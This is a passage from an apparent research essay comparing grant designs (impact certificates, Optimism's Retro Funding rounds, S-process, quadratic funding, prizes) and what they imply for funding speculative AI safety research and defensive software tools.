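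At the end of 2023, Manifund still called certificates its most exciting project, though it had found that funders willing to pay for past work were the hardest participants to recruit. A few months later it was less excited, since it had struggled to attract investors and hadn't found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions. The best projects in the Manifold Community Fund had received no money from investors in advance, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

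The five funders were due to buy certificates from the 2024 round in 2025. Neither they nor Manifund appears to have published what they bought, so the only trial with several independent buyers has no public result.

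## What did Optimism learn from rewarding work after the fact?

Optimism runs a network of blockchains that handle transactions more cheaply than Ethereum, and it earns fees when people use them. It set aside 859 million of its OP tokens to reward work that had already helped the network, in a program now called Retro Funding.

Optimism had committed 76.4 million OP, about 9% of the reserve, by June 2025, according to its Budget Board's *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8*. The table draws mostly on *RetroPGF/RF Evolution & Numbers*, a compilation by LamprosDAO, a group active in Optimism's governance. Rounds 2 and 3 were in 2023, rounds 4 to 6 in 2024, and Season 7 in the first half of 2025.

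| Round | Money | Judges | How they decided | Top recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1M | 24 badgeholders | Quadratic voting | Ethers, go-ethereum, ETHGlobal |
| 2 | 10M OP | 74 badgeholders | Mean of the amounts they proposed | Protocol Guild, L2BEAT, go-ethereum |
| 3 | 30M OP | 145 badgeholders | Median of the amounts they proposed, with at least 17 votes | Protocol Guild, go-ethereum, Solidity |
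| 4 | 10M OP | 133 badgeholders | Votes on usage metrics | Layer3, Zora, LI.FI |
| 5 | 8M OP | 84 badgeholders, 27 guest experts | Votes on projects in one category each | go-ethereum, Protocol Guild, Solidity |
| 6 | 2.4M OP | 102 badgeholders, 76 randomly chosen users | Votes on projects | Open Source Observer, numbaNERDs, EAS |
| Season 7, applications | up to 8M OP | Badgeholders and guests | Vote on scoring algorithms | Uniswap, Aerodrome, Velodrome |
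| Season 7, developer tools | up to 8M OP | Badgeholders and guests | Vote on scoring algorithms | Viem, Hardhat, Solidity |

The recurring names are connected to software that all of Ethereum relies on. Protocol Guild is a collective of Ethereum's core developers, go-ethereum is a program for running the network, and Solidity is a language for writing applications on it.

### Seventeen votes or nothing

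Round 3 attracted 1,594 applicants. Badgeholders excluded 967 of them, many for spam, and then had a month to judge 643 projects, according to Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* (2024). Spending half an hour on each project would have taken a badgeholder about eight working weeks.

Badgeholders proposed an amount of OP for each project they chose to review. Projects with at least 17 votes received the median of the proposed amounts, and the rest received nothing. A project that 16 badgeholders each valued at 500,000 OP would have received nothing, while one that 17 each valued at 45,000 OP would have received about that much.

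Teams near the cutoff therefore had a strong incentive to lobby. In a small poll that Optimism itself calls unrepresentative, badgeholders reported more than 15 private messages each from applicants. Open Source Observer, an organisation that collects data on open-source projects, has worked with Optimism since round 2. Its *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* concludes that very large rounds turn into popularity contests. Voters found it hard to tell a weak project from a good one that nobody had heard of.

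The rewards were also surprisingly even. A project in the top 1% got about 300,000 OP, less than seven times the median of 45,000. Protocol Guild got the most, 660,000, but it had over 100 full-time contributors, so each one's share was about 6,000. The 112 people who applied as individuals averaged about 15,000.

The fifth of projects that brought Optimism the most fees received only 5% of the rewards. Optimism considered this a failure to reward the builders who drive its growth. Many voters had seen the program as support for public goods, and one said he favoured self-funded teams over those with investors. Under Optimism's own principle, "impact = profit", contributors should earn as much as they contribute, so an application that already earns a lot from its users arguably needs only a small top-up. The 5% share shows that voters did not reward fee revenue, but it is weaker evidence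 that they chose badly.

### Metrics, then experts

In 2024 Optimism limited each round to one kind of work. Round 4 covered only applications, and badgeholders no longer judged them one by one. According to Cervone, a co-founder of Open Source Observer, they instead chose among 16 usage metrics and weighted each one, which produced a single formula for all of the roughly 200 projects.

Voters found this much easier, and they generally thought the top projects got a fair reward. But the metrics missed quality and momentum, and a bonus for open-source software was too complicated to enforce consistently. One voter, replying to Optimism's *Season 7* proposal, suspected that people preferred round 4 simply because its rewards were the least even, and doubted that Layer3 deserved its 500,000 OP.

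Round 5 covered the software on which Optimism's blockchains run, and voters went back to judging projects. Each voter judged a single category of 20 to 30 projects. The organisers also invited 27 outside experts to vote, whom an algorithm had picked using data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The experts chose different projects from the other voters and divided the money differently. In a survey after both sets of results came out, about 80% of respondents preferred the experts' version, according to Open Source Observer.

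That is a point in the experts' favour, although liking an allocation doesn't show that it led to better software. The comparison may also have been unfair to the badgeholders. One commenter noted that the organisers had discouraged the two groups from talking, so the badgeholders could not ask the experts for advice, as sensible non-experts would.

The rewards in round 5 were again too even. Cervone, writing from memory, attributed this to how people voted. Many gave 1% or 2% of the money to every project that had done something useful, and few gave any project more than 10%, so even an important project got a median of 3% to 5%. A team that expected 4% could therefore get more by splitting its work into five projects at 1.5% each, or 7.5% in all.

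Voters also tended to reward visible work. In round 6, Open Source Observer entered its reports and data analysis as one project and the data system behind them as another. The reports won 88,000 OP, more than any other entry, while the system won 36,000 OP although it had taken far more work. Cervone published this as a criticism of the program, and it is more believable because his own organisation received both rewards.

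Open Source Observer concluded from these rounds that people are good at judging which of two projects is more valuable but bad at saying how much more. It proposed using data to set the amounts and having people correct them.

### One scoring algorithm, step by step

In Season 7, Optimism put this into practice by asking badgeholders to choose a scoring algorithm. *Retro Funding S7*, by cerv1.eth, describes the three options for applications. Superscale favoured projects with the most current use, Acceleratooor favoured growth, and Goldilocks favoured steady use.

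All three started from the same four monthly figures for each project:

- the money that users had deposited in it, known as total value locked
- the number of transactions
- the fees that those transactions generated
- the number of users, counted by their accounts on the social network Farcaster

Each figure was then turned into three measures. Adoption is this month's value. Growth is the increase since last month, with any fall counted as zero. Retention is the smaller of this month's value and last month's. The algorithm weights each measure, adds up the results and pays projects according to their scores.

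In this simplified example, only deposits count. Three invented projects each hold $100 million this month but held different amounts last month.

| | Last month | This month | Adoption | Growth | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | $100M | $100M | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Newcomer | $20M | $100M | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Shrinking | $180M | $100M | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Suppose the weights are 30% for adoption, 10% for growth and 60% for retention, and projects split the money for each measure in proportion to their scores. Steady and Shrinking then get about 37% each, and Newcomer gets 25%. If growth and retention swap weights, Newcomer gets 71% and the others about 15% each.

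Retention protects the program against deposits made only to raise a project's score, because a deposit that stays for one month adds to adoption and growth but not to retention. The measures penalize decline less, since Shrinking lost $80 million and still gets as much as Steady.

The Goldilocks algorithm won with 53 approvals, against 36 for Superscale and 16 for Acceleratooor. But in simulations on earlier data, the deposit service Aave and the trading service Aerodrome were among the top three under every algorithm. Even Acceleratooor favoured large projects because it measured growth in dollars, so growing from $1 billion to $1.1 billion counted for more than growing from $1 million to $50 million.

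Voters did not find the choice easier. Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* reports that badgeholders struggled to understand the trade-offs, and that many picked whichever algorithm most benefited their favourite projects. This brought back much of the popularity contest that the new design was supposed to remove.

### What Season 7 achieved

Cervone evaluated both halves of Season 7, asking which projects got the money, what measurable effect they had on Optimism's network and whether the money was well spent. By then Optimism had paid out 6.6 million of the 8 million OP for each half, in five of six monthly rounds.

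| | Applications | Developer tools |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 200 of 325 applicants | 97 of 242 applicants |
| Median reward | 9,000 OP | 24,700 OP |
| Largest reward | 330,000 OP | 356,000 OP |

For applications, he compared January 2025 with June. Deposits in the projects rose by $800 million, or 21%, and their transactions rose by 29%. Over the same months, deposits on the rival network Arbitrum fell by $580 million.

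These results look weaker on closer inspection. Deposits on Optimism's whole network grew by only $417 million, so deposits in projects outside the program fell by about $380 million, and nearly half of the funded projects' gain may have moved from those projects. Two established services, Uniswap and Morpho, accounted for more than the entire gain, while deposits in the other funded projects fell by $235 million. Other programs were also paying for deposits at the time, and teams that knew they would score well were more likely to apply.

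More use did not bring in more money either. Users' fees across the network fell from 4,240 ETH in January to 2,206 ETH in June. Cervone calculated that Optimism earned 1.17 times as much in the first half of 2025 as it gave to applications, up from 0.56 in the period around round 4. But some of that improvement came from a fall in the price of OP, which made the rewards cheaper. At round 4's exchange rate, the ratio would have been about 0.83. Counting the developer-tool rewards as well lowers the 1.17 to about 0.59. All of these ratios count all of Optimism's revenue, although nobody knows how much of it the rewards produced.

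The value of developer tools was harder to measure because transactions show which application somebody used but not which tools its programmers relied on. Cervone searched public code for the tools and found them in 177 projects, whose contracts were involved in about 45% of the network's transactions. He estimated that rebuilding the tools once would cost at least $26.8 million, and that it would cost $862 million if every application had to build its own. He attributed 12% of the second figure, or $103 million, to Optimism, because on average about 12% of the projects using a tool belonged to Optimism's builders.

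The $103 million is an estimate of what the tools are worth, and most of them existed long before Season 7, so it is weak evidence of what the rewards added. The tools had 36 full-time maintainers, about three more (8.5%) than in April 2023.

The interviews are better evidence on that question. One maintainer said they would not have touched the tool that year without the OP. Solo, part-time maintainers often said the rewards let them put this work ahead of other projects, while established maintainers treated the money more like an endowment. Growing application teams called the rewards decisive for hiring and for extending their best work, but the largest projects did not change their plans.

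Well-established projects active on several of Optimism's blockchains received 49% of the application rewards, and projects less than a year old received 32%. Paying in proportion to past use sends most of the money to teams that would have carried on without it. Still, only about a third of Season 7's application recipients had also won money in round 4, so the program did reach new teams.

Cervone's organisation built the scoring algorithms, so he was partly evaluating his own work. He acknowledged the main weakness, that none of these comparisons establishes causation. His most useful suggestion was to take projects that barely qualified, fund a random half of them and compare the two halves later. Optimism could have run this cheap experiment from the start.

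### Gaming the measures

Optimism expected people to game the metrics. Its *Retro Funding 2025* cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people treat it as a target, and concludes that the metrics must keep changing. But builders want stable rules, and frequent changes to the algorithm in Season 7 made it harder for them to trust the program.

There is little evidence of outright cheating, and most of it comes from people's impressions. GFX Labs, which votes in Optimism's governance, complained of years of "whack-a-mole" with projects that exploited the program without convincingly explaining what they had contributed. In round 3, one badgeholder reported that a project had listed the money it had already received but concealed tokens it was due to receive a year later.

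There is better evidence that teams changed their behaviour to qualify. More than 50 projects made their code public to apply for round 4, when open-source projects could earn a bonus. This may have helped other programmers, or it may have been a formality that lasted only until the projects were paid. Cervone raised the same doubt.

Rewards could also raise the scores used to set later rewards. Large projects told interviewers that they often spent their OP on incentive programs, which pay people to use a service. If those payments attract deposits, the project's score rises and it earns more OP. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, and the project may keep few of the new users once the payments stop.

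### From 87 million OP to none

Optimism paid its rewards in its own token, OP, whose price later fell sharply. OP traded at $3.61 when Optimism announced round 4, according to Unchained's *Optimism's $3 Billion Retroactive Funding Round Draws Criticism for Name Change*, so that round's 10 million OP would have been worth about $36 million. In July 2025 GFX Labs valued 87 million OP at $47 million, or about 54 cents each, and at that price the same 10 million would have been worth about $5.4 million.

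The 87 million was the Budget Board's first proposal for the year after Season 7. The board wanted to raise the rewards' value in ETH by 10%, which meant roughly doubling the number of tokens because OP's price had fallen so far. GFX Labs objected that this would add about 5% to the tokens in circulation, and wanted the program's supporters to show that the rewards would do more good than destroying the tokens.

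Nobody could show that. A week later Optimism's Budget Board proposed 20 million OP for Season 8 alone, but the board settled on 5 million, 69% less than in Season 7. At least 3.65 million of the 5 million was for developer tools. Optimism's *S7 ROI Summary & Learnings* gives the program's "unclear" return as the reason for the cuts, and says that none of Optimism's evaluations had included the cost of running the programs.

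Optimism also stopped asking badgeholders to choose the algorithms. For Season 8, Open Source Observer would maintain them under the Optimism Foundation's oversight, and badgeholders would vote only on budgets and on what kinds of work to reward. It's unclear how much of the 5 million Optimism paid out. In January 2026, a participant replying to Optimism's *Season 9 Governance Fund Missions* wrote that Retro Funding had been closed for six months.

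Retro Funding is not running in 2026. Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) says that the program will pause for at least 12 months while Optimism concentrates on business customers, and that the Foundation will propose new uses for some or all of the roughly 775 million OP still in reserve. In June, *Governance Update #12* announced that the Citizens' House, the chamber responsible for the program, would stop operating indefinitely.

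Optimism now spends half of its network revenue buying back OP. By August 7, 2026, it had bought about 9.45 million tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Optimism Buyback Passes 9.45 Million OP Tokens in Three Purchases*. That is nearly twice the Season 8 budget.

### What depends on the blockchain

Optimism had two advantages that most funders lack. Its blockchains record every transaction publicly, so anyone can check how much people use an application. Optimism also earns fees from that use, which gives it a commercial reason to reward applications that increase it and a rough way to tell whether it is paying too much. Even so, after several years it could not show that the rewards had caused any growth. A funder of AI safety research, which can't count users and earns nothing from them, should expect even more difficulty showing that its rewards work.

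A payer can also misjudge work by focusing on its own interests. About a fifth of Season 7's application rewards went to projects that were active almost entirely on Base, a blockchain run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Base later announced that it would move from Optimism's software to its own, according to TodayOnChain's *Optimism's OP Labs cuts 20% of staff to 'do fewer things well'*. Those projects may have been just as useful to their users afterwards, but Optimism had less to gain from them.

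The lessons about judges also apply to funders that don't use a blockchain. Any panel that has to price hundreds of unfamiliar projects is likely to favour famous names and spread the money too evenly. Smaller categories help, and so does having voters rank projects and using a fixed rule to turn the rankings into amounts. Requiring a minimum number of votes encourages lobbying. Teams also have a reason to split their work if every entry tends to get a little money, which a funder can reduce by counting related entries as one.

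Regular payments should also work in other fields. Before Season 7, builders told Optimism that rewards came too rarely and varied too much to plan around. Tmm, who works on the popular developer tool Viem, said his team couldn't rely on them alone. According to Optimism, builders strongly preferred the monthly payments. Some also found scores based on data more credible than voters' opinions. Paying in dollars would have removed another uncertainty, since teams that kept the OP they earned in 2024 lost most of its value.

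Optimism stopped the monthly payments with about nine-tenths of its 859 million OP reserve unspent. Someone who built a free tool in late 2025 in the hope of a later reward has no program to apply to. Optimism's governance could always vote to spend the reserve on something else, although it had looked like a promise to such people.

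## Which design suits speculative safety research?

Suppose Ana, a mathematician with no record in AI, wants $400,000 to work for three years on a theory of when an AI system will keep the goals it learned in training. Six alignment experts hear the idea. One loves it, and the other five would spend the money elsewhere. Ana expects to have nothing to show until the third year ends, and she may have nothing even then.

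### One proposal, four designs

If Ana applies to a foundation, a program officer will handle her application. If the officer is equally likely to share any of the six experts' views, Ana has a one-in-six chance of an enthusiastic reader, who could probably get her the money within about six months. Any other officer would ask around, hear mostly lukewarm opinions and decline. Even an enthusiast might offer only two years of funding, since Coefficient Giving's first grants under its AI governance call typically lasted one or two years. Ana would then need to renew her grant a year before she had any results.

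In an S-process round, the six experts are the recommenders. The enthusiast values Ana's first dollar at 10, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $400,000. The enthusiast has enough other options to stop funding Ana once the next dollar is worth only 3, so she gets $280,000, and the other five can't prevent it. If the round had averaged the six experts' valuations, her first dollar would have been worth only 1.7 and she would have received nothing. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the decision would come about five months after a yearly deadline.

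The enthusiast has to study the application first, though. If SFF's recommenders each picked their 50 of 200 proposals at random, Ana's only supporter would have a one-in-four chance of reading hers, and her expected grant would be $70,000. That is close to the $67,000 she could expect from the officer, who has a one-in-six chance of paying her $400,000. The S-process is much better for Ana only if its recommenders find the proposals that suit them.

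Suppose a quadratic funding round has a $100,000 matching pool. The enthusiast and nine friends each give Ana's project $100, and 20 other projects each have 50 donors giving $20. Ana's full match would be $9,000 and each rival's $49,000, so the pool covers about a tenth of each match and Ana gets $910. With the donations she has $1,910, less than half a percent of what she needs. If the pool could cover every match in full, 64 donors of $100 would fund the whole project. But if only one expert in six likes the idea, about 384 experts would have to study it to find 64 donors.

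A retroactive funder pays Ana nothing for three years. If the enthusiast among the six experts then values her work at $3 million and the rest value it at zero, a funder that pays the median gives her nothing. If two more judges each valued it at $1 million, the median would rise to $500,000, which is still less than she would owe on $400,000 borrowed for three years at 15%. An investor who thought she had a 10% chance of success would want a reward of about $6 million, even if the funder were certain to pay when she succeeded.

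| Design | What Ana gets | When | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program officer | $400,000 or nothing | Within about six months | Which officer reads the proposal |
| S-process | About $280,000 or nothing | About five months after the deadline | Whether the enthusiast studies it |
| Quadratic funding | About $1,900 | Soon after the round | How many people understand the idea |
| Retroactive funding | Nothing, then perhaps $500,000 | After three years | Whether somebody lends her the money |

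The last row depends on the same kind of judgment as the first two, because whoever lends Ana the money has to believe in her before there are results. Only an expert with a budget is likely to support her. Whether that is good for AI safety depends on how often such experts are right.

### Reviewers of the same proposal

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and had 43 scientists assess 25 real applications. Different reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more similar than ratings of different applications, so the result of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal.

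All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so they were probably similar in quality. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) showed with other grant reviews that measured agreement can fall sharply when a study includes only the strongest proposals, so reviewers may still be able to tell good work from bad.

A much larger study supports a middle view. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications rather than the reviewers or circumstances. Reliability averaged 0.50 to 0.65, and researchers usually call 0.75 good. Habitually harsh or generous reviewers accounted for only 3% of the disagreement, so replacing them would hardly reduce it. Reviewers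 chosen for their expertise disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members.

For a single reviewer, the earlier studies that Hesselberg and colleagues cite put reliability between 0.17 and 0.37. If one reviewer's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* at 0.26, the figure for the Austrian Science Fund, the average score of six reviewers has a reliability of 0.68, and that of three reviewers only 0.51. Twelve SFF recommenders who each study a quarter of the proposals give each proposal about three readers. Averaging their scores would therefore be a poor way to rank applicants, even apart from its effect on Ana.

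*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among the experts, usually three to a proposal, who assessed applications for European Union research fellowships and training. But those experts were scoring a familiar kind of proposal. An alignment agenda may rest on a disputed theory of how AI will develop, so two experts can understand it fully and still disagree about whether it matters.

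Panels are better at rejecting weak proposals than at choosing among strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund weaker applications 81–82% of the time, but only 33–35% of the time for the top ones. Pairs with more expertise did not agree more often. A safety funder could reasonably let several people screen out hopeless or dangerous work and then let one person choose from the rest.

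### Whether the scores predict anything

Reviewers might disagree with one another and still be right on average. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, tested this on more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, even after Li and Agha controlled for the scientist's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. Science News reported that grants with scores ten points worse were 19% less likely to produce a high-impact paper and 14% less likely to produce a patent. Reviewers therefore seem to have learned something from the proposals that the applicants' records didn't show.

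Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) disputed how useful this is. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, they reanalyzed the same data, using only the grants that had scored in the best fifth, where the difficult choices lie. Within that group, the scores poorly predicted which grants would produce more. The two findings are compatible if reviewers can tell a first-rate proposal from a mediocre one but can't rank the first-rate ones.

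Both studies cover only grants that the NIH funded, and Ana's average score would have been too low to get one. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) points out that novel ideas are less likely to get high ratings from every reviewer, so a funder that uses the average score will tend to miss them. If so, proposals that split a panel should do unusually well when funded.

*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* looked for this pattern in 227 biomedical grants, chosen from 2,063 applications and scored by a median of ten reviewers. Grants with better average scores had more citations, but disagreement among the reviewers made no difference. This is the most direct evidence against relying on one champion, but it is weaker than it looks because all 227 had averages good enough to get through an 11% acceptance rate, so none had one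 admirer and nine sceptics. It still suggests that a funder shouldn't treat disagreement in itself as a sign of quality.

These findings apply only partly to AI safety. Biomedical panels judge work in mature fields, and researchers can check the panels' choices against later citations. In AI safety, a heavily cited paper may do nothing to reduce risk, and may even help developers build more capable systems. The result that transfers best is Li and Agha's finding that experts can learn something useful by reading a proposal closely. A recommender who has 36 minutes or relies on an AI summary may learn much less.

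### Three years without a deliverable

Ana also needs a funder who will leave her alone. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute picks people, gives them freedom and tolerates early failure. The NIH funds projects with more specific aims for three to five years, and cuts off the money at once if it doesn't renew the grant.

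According to MIT News, the study followed 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 and tracked their work through 2006. It compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 scientists with the NIH's MERIT awards, all NIH-funded. The institute's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, with roughly twice as many among the most cited 1%. They also produced more flops and moved into new subjects more often.

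The institute didn't choose its scientists at random. Azoulay and colleagues matched them with others who had similar records, but the judges may have picked people who were about to do great work anyway. Nintil, a science policy blog, suggests the effect is probably too large to be true, and notes that Azoulay himself wasn't sure how far the model would scale beyond a small elite.

In AI safety, the closest match is Coefficient's grant to Resolution, which gives several years of support to a leader with a long record. The study is less relevant to Ana, who has no such record, but it still matters for the two-year grant an officer might offer her, because a review halfway through can help or hurt.

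Suppose a funder backs ten projects like Ana's and one of them will succeed. Funding all ten for three years costs $4 million. Dropping half of them after two years reduces the total to $3.3 million. If the funder can reliably see by then which project is working, it keeps that one and spends $3.3 million per success. If it can't tell the projects apart, the cut is random and the successful project survives only half the time, so the average cost per success rises to $6.7 million. Research with nothing to show for three years is closer to the second case, so a funder that likes Ana's plan should commit to all three years.

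### What funders say about their past grants

Safety funders have made grants for more than a decade, so they could check which of their own judgments held up, but few have done so publicly. Hazell (2026), a grantmaker at Coefficient, says in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that funders like Coefficient have a strong record of starting organisations and careers that would not otherwise have existed. Successes such as MATS support this claim, but Coefficient has published no matching list of failed grants, so an outsider can't calculate a hit rate.

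The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, is unusually open about what it pays for. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported on 327 grants worth $12.16 million that it paid between January 2022 and April 2023, after accepting 37% of applications. Their report shows other funders what kind of work the fund supported, but not how the work turned out. Fifty-two grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to report on their grants publicly. Scott Alexander did follow up on his Astral Codex Ten grants. According to *Mo Putera's Quick takes*, he collected updates from one group of grantees after a year and from another after three, covering about $3 million in grants, only some of it for AI safety.

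A commenter in the discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* gives reasons why so little analysis is published. Few people can do it well, and publicly criticizing colleagues in a close-knit field takes a thick skin. Coefficient and Longview will also get their money whether or not they publish, and publishing exposes them to attack. When another participant asked in April 2026 what Manifund had done, Austin Chen pointed to a cost-effectiveness study of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety. Manifund had nothing else on the way. Videos are a natural place to start because they come with audience figures.

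*GiveWell for AI safety* was based on about 20 hours of trying to compare safety organisations, and it predicted that 100 hours would lead to quite different conclusions.

Forecasting has the same bias toward work with visible results. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) collected 18 safety proposals that were open at the end of July and defined an outcome for each. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, the outcome was that a leading AI company or a government institute would document using them in an official evaluation. The paper left out proposals that had no suitable outcome. It would probably have left out Ana's, so a donor who relied on such forecasts would not see her proposal.

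### Would judges agree on what past work was worth?

A retroactive funder needs judges who can put a value on finished work, though it doesn't need forecasts. Alexander has tried to find out how people who know the field would value such work. His first survey, in 2024, asked readers to value various goods relative to one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from MATS. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* gives the medians of the 50 responses he kept, out of 61.

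In those units, an AI academic was worth 5, an extraordinary policy expert 15, a typical policy expert 0.7, and a five-percentage-point improvement in US AI policy 65. Respondents valued one researcher as much as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker, so by their medians the policy improvement was worth about $8.1 million.

One commenter found that figure absurdly low for the government that can regulate all the leading AI companies. Another would have preferred 32.5 good makers of explanatory videos, which the survey valued equally, but thought any clarification of "5%" would change the answer greatly. A third objected that people who fit the survey's description of an exceptional researcher might differ in impact by a factor of more than 10,000. A retroactive funder would need to know where in that range the researcher it was paying fell.

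Alexander warned that the answers behind the $125,000 median varied widely. The medians hardly changed when he separated policy people from technical people, which is mildly encouraging. But a median doesn't show how much people disagree, and a funder that paid the median would give Ana nothing.

In October 2026 Scott Alexander asked people who know AI safety or grantmaking to weigh about 80 AI safety accomplishments, as part of an effort to model some grantmaking decisions and perhaps one day automate them (Astral Codex Ten). In an optional second version, respondents predict how Alexander himself would answer. This can separate two kinds of disagreement. Suppose Alexander rates a result at 2 and a respondent rates it at 10. If the respondent correctly predicts his 2, the two hold different views of AI risk. If the respondent predicts 10, at least part of the gap comes from the difficulty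 of turning views into numbers.

With retroactive payment, a large panel of judges could set fair prices if the judges disagreed only because of random error, which shrinks as a funder adds judges. If they disagreed because their outlooks differed, the funder would have to decide whose outlook to pay for, however large the panel. Alexander does not appear to have published the results.

Other evidence suggests that outlooks differ widely. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) praised researchers who had pursued ambitious safety ideas that didn't work out, and complained that jobs and funding discourage ambition. He had planned to list the researchers, but became uncomfortable about whom to include. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, replied that he was glad people had pursued the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano. But he thought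 mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers, had probably been bad for the field because of what its researchers could have done instead. Manifund's favourite success, however, is Timaeus, which works in an area close to interpretability.

The arguments go beyond research. Many people in the field now regard Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 as a mistake. *What just happened?* faults much of the alignment community for failing to criticise AI companies until recently. A judge who accepts that criticism would mark down a lot of work that other judges would reward.

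Even the value of the field as a whole is in dispute. Putera summarised a 2026 survey in which 125 of Alexander's readers estimated how likely AI was to kill or permanently disempower humanity. Technical alignment researchers gave estimates 8 percentage points lower with the current amount of alignment research than if companies did only the alignment research that serves their immediate business. Among people who work on AI capabilities, the difference was 18 points. Only three alignment researchers took part, so the comparison is little more than an anecdote, but the two groups differed even before anyone tried to divide the credit among projects.

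Experts therefore don't seem to agree well enough for a single panel to set prices for conceptual alignment research. They might agree on the value of narrower achievements, such as a proof of a conjecture that several groups had already said they wanted.

### Prizes for alignment ideas

One test of that possibility is the set of prizes ARC offered in early 2022 for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows even when a false answer would look better to its trainers. According to Christiano and Mark Xu's *ELK prize results* (2022), ARC received 197 proposals in about two months. It awarded 32 of them $5,000 to $20,000 each and gave another 24 honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

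ARC bought many ideas at an average of about $1,400 per proposal. It could judge them quickly because it had described the problem in detail and its researchers could look for a case in which a proposed method would fail. They found such cases for the main families of ideas, so the contest produced no solution, and ARC's later research took a different direction. A prize of up to $20,000 suited a few weeks of thought, but it would have paid for only about two months of Ana's project.

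The Inverse Scaling Prize, also in 2022, offered $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, which all received the lowest prize of $5,000. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues then tried the 11 tasks on models trained with five times as much computing power. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four of them. The tasks were still useful, since researchers learned where the trend reversed, but judges who had waited a year might have ranked them differently.

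A researcher also has to trust that the money will be there. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI. FTX collapsed that November, with the main prizes unawarded. Today's funders depend on AI fortunes much as the Future Fund depended on FTX. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter quoted an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. At 10%, the chance over Ana's three years is about 15%, and she would bear that risk on top of the risk that her theory fails.

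Prizes are nevertheless growing. thezvi's *AI #189* mentions an SFF prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping AI companies inspect one another. Entrants can aim at that goal and judges can recognise progress toward it, whereas Ana can't offer a goal that clear.

### When all the experts are wrong

The case for expert choice assumes that at least one expert will like a good idea. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. People from one circle can easily share a mistake, and if these grantmakers do, adding another of them to a panel won't fix it.

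Suppose each of six recommenders has a one-in-six chance of seeing the merit in a good but strange proposal. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one of them sees it is 67%. If the six belong to two schools of thought, and everyone within a school thinks alike, the chance is 31%. Adding a seventh recommender from either school leaves it at 31%, but adding an outsider with a different background raises it to 38%, even if that outsider sees the merit in only one such proposal in ten.

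Insiders may also judge the applicant instead of the idea. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* urges Open Philanthropy to hire some of the very few people who can assess conceptual research on its technical merit, without relying on credentials. Coefficient moved within 12 days to back Jacob Tsimerman, an outsider with a Fields Medal. Ana is also an outsider, but she has no medal, and an officer has no quick way to tell whether she is a crank.

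This is a strong objection to relying on a few insiders, but it does little to support crowd funding. Manifund's round gave the most say to committed effective altruists, who probably share many of the insiders' assumptions. Ana also needs one unusual person with a budget more than popularity. Retroactive rewards could in principle help an outsider whom every insider had dismissed, because a finished proof can persuade people whom a proposal couldn't. But the outsider would first have to find the money for three years of work.

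A better remedy is to give some budgets to people from outside the usual circle, such as mathematicians, security researchers or critics of the field. SFF's Freedom and Fairness tracks already do something like this, and a regranting program could do it with budgets of $50,000 each. Short contests such as ARC's could help find these people, since entries show how they think. The new grantmakers would sometimes back worthless projects, but small budgets would limit the loss. Donors can also act on their own judgment. After three rounds as a recommender, thezvi encouraged readers to back causes they thought better than his, especially obscure ones, and told them they didn't need his approval.

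## Which design suits defensive tools that people use?

Suppose Ben maintains a free program that finds security flaws in other software and writes fixes, called patches. It has 50,000 users, of whom 200 donate. Upkeep costs $300,000 a year, mostly for two engineers. A funder can learn far more about Ben's program than about Ana's theory, because people already use it. But the first version took two years and $400,000 to build, and it had no users during that time.

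### One tool, four designs

A program officer could have paid for the first version based on Ben's record and plan. The officer could also pay for the upkeep, since $300,000 a year is an ordinary grant at Coefficient Giving. But upkeep never ends, so the officer has to investigate again every year or two, and one who is looking for rare, enormous successes may lose interest by the eighth year of maintenance.

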